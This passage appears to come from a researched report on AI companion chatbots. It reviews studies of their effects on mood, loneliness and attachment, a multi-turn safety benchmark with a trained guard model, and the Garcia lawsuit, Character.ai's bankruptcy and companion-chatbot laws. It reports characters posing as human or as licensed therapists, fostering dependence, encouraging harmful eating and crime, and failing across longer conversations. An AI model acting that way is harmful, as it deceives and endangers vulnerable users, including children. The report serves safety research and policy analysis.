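Deng and colleagues conclude that romantic characters are particularly risky for vulnerable users, but the evidence is thin. None of the changes with romantic partners was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the anxious group gained more from romantic characters than anyone else did. Dividing 10 or 23 people among four roles also leaves very few in each. Participants chose their own characters, so people who felt worse to begin with may have picked romantic partners. The safest conclusion is that mentors and friends reliably improve people's mood for a few minutes.

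Improved mood isn't the same as safety, either. Replika's supportive replies to users with eating disorders might well have made them feel better.

Depression scores fell during the week of chatting in the two most depressed groups, but there was no comparison group, so the scores might have fallen without the chats. The researchers also report that depression rebounded in the mild distress group after the chats stopped. This result is unreliable because the group had only 10 people and the test statistic they give (Z = 1.05) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, not the 0.040 they report.

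The logs partly support the fiction defence. Moderation software flagged 24% of the exchanges in the group with few symptoms, compared with 6% to 11% in the others, and nearly all the flagged exchanges involved violence or harassment. Much of this was probably people enjoying a fight scene. Counting flagged messages is therefore a poor way to find users at risk.

### Longer conversations and a specialised guard

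Both studies leave open how much the harm depends on the model behind the character. Liao and colleagues compared ten models in *CompanionSafe*, using 1,300 combinations of a simulated user, a matching character card and a situation. The tests covered 13 kinds of harm. A Gemini model played the user and pressed for one harmful behaviour. The model under test saw only the character card and the conversation. A Claude model then judged whether the behaviour had occurred and agreed almost perfectly with human judges (a kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement).

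On average, 9.8% of conversations were unsafe when the character replied once, 19.7% with three replies, 25.1% with five and 28.1% with seven. In 84% of the seven-reply conversations that became unsafe, the character's first reply was safe, so a developer who tests only single messages would miss most of these failures.

This doesn't mean that each reply is riskier than the last, because a longer conversation has more replies that can go wrong. If every reply had an independent 9.8% chance of being unsafe, the share of unsafe seven-reply conversations would be:

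1 − (1 − 0.098)⁷ = 0.51, or 51%

The real figure was much lower. Drift in emotional conversations could still add to the risk, but these results don't show it.

The choice of model mattered more than the length of the conversation. Across the four lengths, GPT-5.6 Luna was unsafe in 3.8% of conversations and Qwen3-32B in 43.2%. Even the safer models had trouble with relationships. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate was close to zero for several kinds of harmful content but 27% in tests of infidelity. The tests deliberately pressured the models, and the researchers chose the simulated user that provoked the most failures, so ordinary users should see lower rates.

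Liao's team also used the failures to train a guard, a separate model that checks each reply. They found the first bad reply in every unsafe conversation. They then labelled the conversation up to the previous reply as safe, and the same conversation with the bad reply added as unsafe, so that the guard could learn where a conversation goes wrong.

The guard was right on 73.5% of new examples, compared with 59.6% for the best existing guard and 72.0% for a general Claude model with no special training. Its main advantage was in classifying the kind of harm, particularly control and manipulation, which two of the existing guards never identified correctly. It did worse on conversations from real companion users, but still better than the model it was built from.

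A guard with this accuracy would raise many false alarms in an app full of stories. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and a guard catches 80% of those but also flags 20% of the harmless ones. It would flag 16 harmful replies and 196 harmless ones. The test obscures this problem because more than half of its examples were unsafe.

### Loneliness and attachment

None of these tests measures whether companions make people's lives better or worse over time. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) makes the best case for them. In its experiments, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Another experiment found reductions in loneliness over a week. People benefited more than they expected, mainly because the companion made them feel heard.

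The relief from loneliness that people feel after a chat may not last. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health after three weeks. The chatbot group reported more desire for company after one and two weeks, but not at the end.

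The trial also found little sign of addiction. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of this research, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika in a follow-up four weeks later. However, the researchers had assigned people to Replika, and those who seek out a companion themselves may be more likely to become attached.

A larger trial suggests that attachment can grow without any lasting benefit. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) steered a Llama model towards more or less "relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as expressing emotions and claiming personal experiences. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

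At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the distant ones. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People who used the relationship-seeking versions felt an average of 6 points sadder when conversations ended and wanted more AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better or worse than that of people who used the distant versions.

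About 23% of all participants came to like the AI less while feeling sadder about parting from it, a pattern the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, one more will show this pattern. On average, participants still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend. Knowing what it was didn't prevent attachment, which counts against the claim that only people who mistake fiction for reality can be harmed.

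The trial also hints at how people might react to losing a character. Participants' sadness at parting rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access, and 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. But they had known the AI for only a month, and it was a steered assistant rather than a character with a name and a past. Losing a partner character after three years could be much worse. Kirk and colleagues mention reports of distress after outages and changes to companion apps, but describe this evidence as circumstantial.

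Surveys can follow people for longer, though they are worse at identifying causes. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more loneliness on a single-question measure, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a fall in a broader and more stable measure of social connection. Feeling less connected also predicted more chatbot use later. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

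Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.ai users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still using characters heavily spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The effects were small. Each standard deviation of heavier use went with 0.17 of a standard deviation less time with people, and each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives the size of the whole chain:

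−0.17 × 0.14 = −0.024 standard deviations of well-being

The second survey measured all three at once, so people may have turned to characters because they were already seeing less of others. Heavy users were less likely to take part again. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this, but 63% of the original group did not return.

A small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among users with limited social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions. These users have much to gain from company but few friends who would notice if something went wrong. However, their well-being may have been lower before they started using companions. For most people, the evidence suggests that companions bring temporary relief, with no proven lasting benefit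 and perhaps slight harm from heavy use.

### Stepping out of character

When a conversation becomes dangerous, the app can drop the persona and respond plainly as software. In the Replika test, only 1 of the 79 replies that changed the subject or set a limit was harmful. This figure is only suggestive, because Replika gave so few of these replies and a judge may be inclined to call any refusal safe.

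A lecture in the middle of a scene ruins it for a horror writer, who may then move to an app with fewer safeguards. A character can sometimes refuse without breaking the story. In Deng's study, a cartoon character called Angel Dust turned down a sexual request with a joke that suited him, though the user's mood still fell from 5 to 3. Juneja and Lomidze similarly want companions to express concern and disagreement as well as affection. A character playing a loving partner can object to a plan to stop eating and still be believable.

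Some apps regularly remind users that the character isn't human. This does little for people who already know it, and Deng's team cites recent work arguing that repeated reminders may create new risks. A better time to break character is when it's unclear whether the user means what they wrote. The app could ask once, outside the story, "Is this happening to you?" Some users will lie, but the question takes a novelist only a few seconds to answer and gives a person in trouble a chance to say so.

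### Crisis responses

An app that detects a risk of suicide can show a crisis line number and encourage the user to contact someone. It can put this message beside the chat so that the character doesn't have to deliver it. This is much less disruptive than ending the scene, and it doesn't depend on the character's personality.

It is hard to detect when a crisis message is needed. Tragedies, war stories and murder mysteries are full of the words that trigger these messages, and users who see too many false alarms may stop reading them. The Replika results also suggest that crisis messages would miss much of the harmful advice, since a person who plans to skip meals may never mention suicide. Liao and colleagues' approach of checking the whole conversation should help with these cases, though it would also interrupt more stories that are dark but harmless.

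### Age limits

Character.ai gives younger users fewer characters, a more cautious model and less open-ended chat. Age is easier to check than loneliness or depression, and a company has good reason to be more careful with children. But a 15-year-old who writes fantasy stories with a villain loses a harmless hobby, and adults may have to hand over personal data to prove their age.

Age limits also don't protect vulnerable adults. Everyone in Deng's study was an adult, and 44% were in one of the three groups with more symptoms, even after the researchers excluded people with serious mental health conditions. The researchers suggest asking new users why they came and showing more mentors and friends to those who want emotional support. This avoids a psychological test, but hiding villains from distressed users would sometimes take away the characters they enjoy most. The mildly distressed group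 gained more in mood from antagonists than any other group.

### Limits on what characters may claim

A company could forbid characters from claiming that they are human, hold a professional licence or can treat an illness. This rule would hardly affect Margaret, but it would make a hospital drama unworkable, because the surgeon has to say that she is a surgeon.

A narrower rule would apply only when the user asks about real life. The surgeon could diagnose another character, but if the user described their own chest pain, she would have to stop relying on her invented training and send them to a real doctor. This protects most fiction, but the model has to distinguish real questions from fictional ones, and Walter White's answer shows how hard that can be. An unnecessary interruption spoils a story, but treating a real question as fiction could delay treatment, so it makes sense to interrupt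 more readily when the possible injury is serious.

The same rule could cover claims about the relationship. A possessive lover in a romance might tell a rival that nobody else matters, but the character shouldn't tell a lonely user that they need no other friends. Some users want to be in that scene themselves, and the rule would prevent it.

Relational harm can build up over a year of pleasant messages, so there may be no moment at which to intervene. Zhang and colleagues propose companions that join in with a user's friends or family instead of competing with them. A company could also make its characters seek attachment less. In Kirk's trial, the relationship-seeking versions lost most of their extra appeal within a month, so an ordinary assistant would lose little by being more distant, but a romance would lose a great deal because many readers of love stories want a character who can't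 bear to say goodbye.

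## Who answers for a role-played character

When a role-played character causes harm, a court or regulator may have to decide who is responsible. At least four parties shape the character, and each controls and knows different things.

| Party | What they control | What they can know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, and the terms on which others use the model | How the model behaves in tests, but often not what happens in another company's app |
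| Platform | Age limits, filters, labels, crisis messages and which characters people can find | Users' stated ages, their chats and their complaints |
| User who writes the character | Name, description and sample dialogue | What the character is for, but usually not who talks to it |
| User who talks to it | Their own messages, and whether to stop | Whether the story is about their own life, but not how the company built the model |

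One party can have several of these roles. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.ai, built its own model and ran the app. The pharmacy writes Margaret and runs the service, but it rents the model.

The platform is usually best placed to notice that a particular user is in danger. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), Character.ai gave risk scores to users it had flagged. Someone who writes and shares a possessive boyfriend character wouldn't normally see strangers' chats with it.

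### The Garcia lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

Garcia alleged that Sewell became addicted to Character.ai within a couple of months of downloading it in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones* and wrote in a journal that he had fallen in love with one of them, Daenerys Targaryen. He also used a character that presented itself as a licensed therapist. He withdrew from his family and did worse at school. A real therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media.

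The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide only whether they would support a legal claim. Conway therefore did not rule on whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death.

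Garcia's case against Google concerned the model. She alleged that Shazeer and De Freitas had developed its technology at Google, which refused to release an earlier chatbot in 2021, citing its safety policies. They left to start their own company, and Google later supplied its computing power. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired both founders.

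Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway ruled that, if the allegations were true, Google could be liable as the maker of a component and for aiding the company's wrongdoing. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that this could make any developer liable for whatever other companies build with its model. But Conway relied partly on Google's unusually close involvement, including computing services tailored to the company's needs. A developer that rents the same model to thousands of businesses, including the pharmacy, might be in a stronger position.

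Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.ai settled several lawsuits early in 2026, including Garcia's. No jury heard Garcia's case, and a settlement is neither an admission nor a finding of fault, so the allegations remain unproven.

### Limits on minors and the states' investigations

In 2025 Character.ai stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) quotes the company calling these "extraordinary steps" that were more conservative than those of its peers. The change was voluntary and came more than a year after Sewell's death.

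That December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to Character Technologies and other AI companies about chatbots that flatter users or encourage delusions. They demanded safeguards including safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, according to the Connecticut Attorney General. Such a letter has no legal force of its own, but a company that receives one will find it harder to argue later that it didn't know about a risk.

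Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, the state wants civil penalties, a permanent court order and the surrender of the company's profits. A state can bring such a case on behalf of the public, whereas a family has to connect the app to one child's injury.

### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a post, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company attributed the filing to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if nobody made a workable offer to keep it running. Disney had agreed to pay $20 million to license some of the company's technology, but the deal did not include the app.

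Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice with the bankruptcy court. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) states that their investigation had identified "potential" violations of consumer protection and privacy law. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) alleges more specifically that characters posed as adults and licensed professionals and encouraged children to use illegal drugs and commit crimes.

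The attorneys general also objected that the limits on minors were incomplete and that a new owner could reverse them. They set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. In *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, Rijo (2026) found that none of the nine was in the standard sale contract the company filed on 5 November. The contract also excluded state investigations from the serious problems it defines as a "material adverse effect".

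The first bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, incorporated in Delaware the day before Character Technologies chose it. Character Technologies tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made the company disclose that it was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The initial offer was $10 million in cash plus certain liabilities.

On 23 November, 42 attorneys general challenged the sale. The data covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, and the proposed terms put no limits on what the buyer could do with it. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a promise that a therapist character made to testers: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A character can't keep such a promise because it has no control over what its owner does with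 the chats.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that Character.ai values at over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that the buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or their associated data. As of 5 December, the sale still needs court approval. A hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

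Leaving out minors' accounts meets one of the states' main demands, but perhaps not all of it. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) quotes the states' objection to selling chats that users wrote as minors. Someone who used the app at 16 and is now 19 has an adult account, so the company's statement doesn't clearly protect their older chats. It also doesn't protect children who gave a false age.

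The sale also affects who pays for past harm. According to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows. Someone harmed by a character in 2025 might then have to seek money from the bankrupt company, alongside its other creditors, while the same characters continue under a new owner. A claim against the model's developer could then be worth more than one against the platform.

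### Whether a character's words are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, which can include its power to make someone pay damages for speech. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the think tank AEI, describes how Character Technologies used the amendment as a defence against Garcia's lawsuit. The company argued that courts had consistently dismissed similar claims about harmful speech, even after a minor's suicide. It also argued that users have a right to receive the characters' words, and that the lawsuit would restrict this right.

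Conway accepted part of this argument and let the company assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer vendor assert the rights of young men whom Oklahoma had barred from buying beer. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the model's output is speech "at this stage". She wrote that the defendants had compared their characters to those in video games without explaining how the two were alike. The Supreme Court protects video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters, dialogue and plot.

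A fantasy adventure with a chatbot has all of these, so the comparison seems strong for ordinary role play. It is weaker when a lonely user talks about their day, because there may be no story and nobody at the company wrote the reply or chose an idea to express.

Goldman thinks that words strung together are obviously speech, and that the real question is who the speaker is. FIRE, a free-speech group, warns in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what information AI systems may provide. This concern is serious because the same rule would apply to a chatbot that criticises the government.

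Even if a chatbot's output counts as speech, the First Amendment wouldn't protect all of it. Fraud consists of words, for example, and isn't protected. A court could protect a villain's threats in a story and still punish a company whose character deceives users about who is treating them. The settlement left open whether the output is speech, and Conway's wording suggests she might have changed her mind after hearing more.

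### Whether the app is a product

If a product has a defect that injures someone, its maker can be liable even if the maker was careful. This is called strict liability, and it normally applies to physical things such as cars. Courts don't usually treat ideas or words as products.

Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of an age check or of a way to report problems, but not where they concerned "ideas or expressions within the app". Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

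Eric Goldman calls this distinction "completely nonsensical" on his blog because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. For example, Garcia complained that the app's characters stuttered to seem nervous, displayed the dots that suggest someone is typing, and insisted that they were real people. Each of these behaviors is both a feature of the app and part of a performance.

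Goldman also argues that an app can't be defective for lacking an age check if the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring one. That argument became somewhat weaker in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. The decision doesn't automatically extend to chatbots, since most chatbot conversations aren't sexual.

The distinction may still work if a court asks whether the company could have fixed the problem without removing any character or subject. It could have added an age check or a crisis message without changing Daenerys. Making her less possessive would have changed the fiction, so a claim based on that should face a stronger free-speech defence.

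### Whether anyone could have foreseen the harm

A negligence claim requires a risk that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen. Conway found that the companies' release of the app to the public was enough at this stage, because it created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

Garcia's best evidence was that Google employees had raised concerns before the founders left. They worried that users would "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text, because people are used to someone being accountable for the words they read. The same concern arose with ELIZA in the 1960s, so developers can hardly claim it was unforeseeable.

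However, warning about attachment in general is very different from predicting a suicide. The defendants could also have pointed to other possible causes, since a therapist had diagnosed Sewell with anxiety and a mood disorder. Goldman notes that the court couldn't yet consider what Google or Character Technologies had done to reduce the risk after 2021.

These points matter more for causation than for foreseeability. A company can foresee that some of its millions of users will be ill or very young, even if it doesn't know which ones. It is much harder to prove that a particular death wouldn't have happened without the app. The evidence we now have on how companions respond to simulated users in distress would make foreseeability easier to prove in a new case, but it wouldn't show what caused any one person's death.

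### When a user writes the character

A platform could argue that the person who wrote a harmful character is responsible for it. On Character.ai, users create characters by entering a name, a description and a definition. They can also write a persona for themselves, which affects how characters respond to them. Sewell used several personas, including one called Daenero.

Garcia argued that custom characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. The research supports this at least in part. The model produces every reply, guided by the few sentences that a character card's writer supplies, and the same cards produced far more unsafe conversations with some models than with others.

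How responsible a character's writer is should depend on what they asked for. Someone who writes a strict teacher has little reason to expect the character to discuss self-harm. But someone who writes a character specifically to encourage self-harm and shares it with teenagers has done something wrong, though the platform that published it may share the blame. If the writer is also the only user, holding them responsible makes less sense, particularly if they are 14.

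Section 230, a federal law, generally protects US platforms from liability for what their users post. It covers a character description written by a user more clearly than the character's replies, which the company's own model generates. Courts haven't settled how far the protection extends to generated text.

### Characters who claim to be professionals

Garcia also accused the company of deceptive trade practices. She pointed to characters labelled "Psychologist" or "Therapist", some of which claimed expertise in particular treatments, and to characters that insisted they were human. Conway let this claim proceed. Goldman objects that the labels sound more like gameplay than marketing for licensed services.

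Either description can fit the same character, depending on whether the user is writing a story or asking about their own life. A disclaimer elsewhere on the page may help users who are asking about their own lives, but it would help much less if the character denied it when asked.

Laws on unlicensed practice were written for people and are awkward to apply to a character, so some states have passed new ones. California's AB 489, from 2025, forbids AI systems from using terms that imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice. It would cover many "doctor" characters, and Margaret's nursing career could also be a problem. Illinois went further in 2025 and barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. It is harder to classify a character who never uses the word "therapy" but discusses a user's depression every evening.

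### What companion chatbot laws require

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, followed in January 2026. The table describes both as originally passed. Legislators are still changing rules in this area, so operators should check the current text.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that the agent is an AI | If a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human, and always for known minors | At the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and every three hours while it continues |
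| Crisis protocol | Must aim to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services | Must make reasonable efforts to detect such thoughts, and refer users to crisis services |
| Minors | A reminder every three hours to take a break, and limits on sexual content | No separate rules |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

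Both laws put the duties on whoever operates or provides the companion, since that party can see the conversations and change the app. Neither law puts duties on a user who writes a character or a developer that only supplies the model. Both also exclude ordinary customer-service bots, so the pharmacy probably would not have to follow either law for Margaret. An operator who gave her a long memory and encouraged customers to confide in her every night would have a weaker claim to that exemption.

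The disclosure rules deal with users who think a character is human, but not with those who know it is software and become attached anyway. Someone who chats for an hour every night also never sees a reminder that appears every three hours.

Crisis protocols depend on the user expressing a recognisable thought of suicide or self-harm. In the last exchange Garcia's complaint quotes, Sewell wrote about coming home to the character, and it asked him to. Neither message mentioned death, so software that checked only those messages might have missed the danger. A protocol that also considered his earlier chats would have been more likely to catch it. Neither law requires a response when a user plans to stop eating or gives up seeing friends, the kinds of conversation Replika handled worst.

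California's protections for minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, so a child who enters a false birth year may not be protected. The sexual content rule covers explicit images, and statements that a minor should engage in sexual conduct. A written love scene like the kind Garcia described could fall outside the rule, although other laws might apply.

The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of agent. It requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. It also bans systems that exploit a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Unlike a disclosure rule, this could prohibit a character designed to keep a lonely child from logging off, but a regulator would have to prove both the exploitation and the likely harm.

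The KIDS Act, proposed in the U.S. Congress, would override many state rules on chatbots, according to the California Attorney General's *Don't Call It Kids' Safety if Kids Aren't Safe* (2026). In May 2026, 44 attorneys general opposed it and argued that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed. A single national rule would be easier for a small company to follow than dozens of state ones. But if the federal rule were weaker, a family in California could lose the right to sue under the state's companion law.
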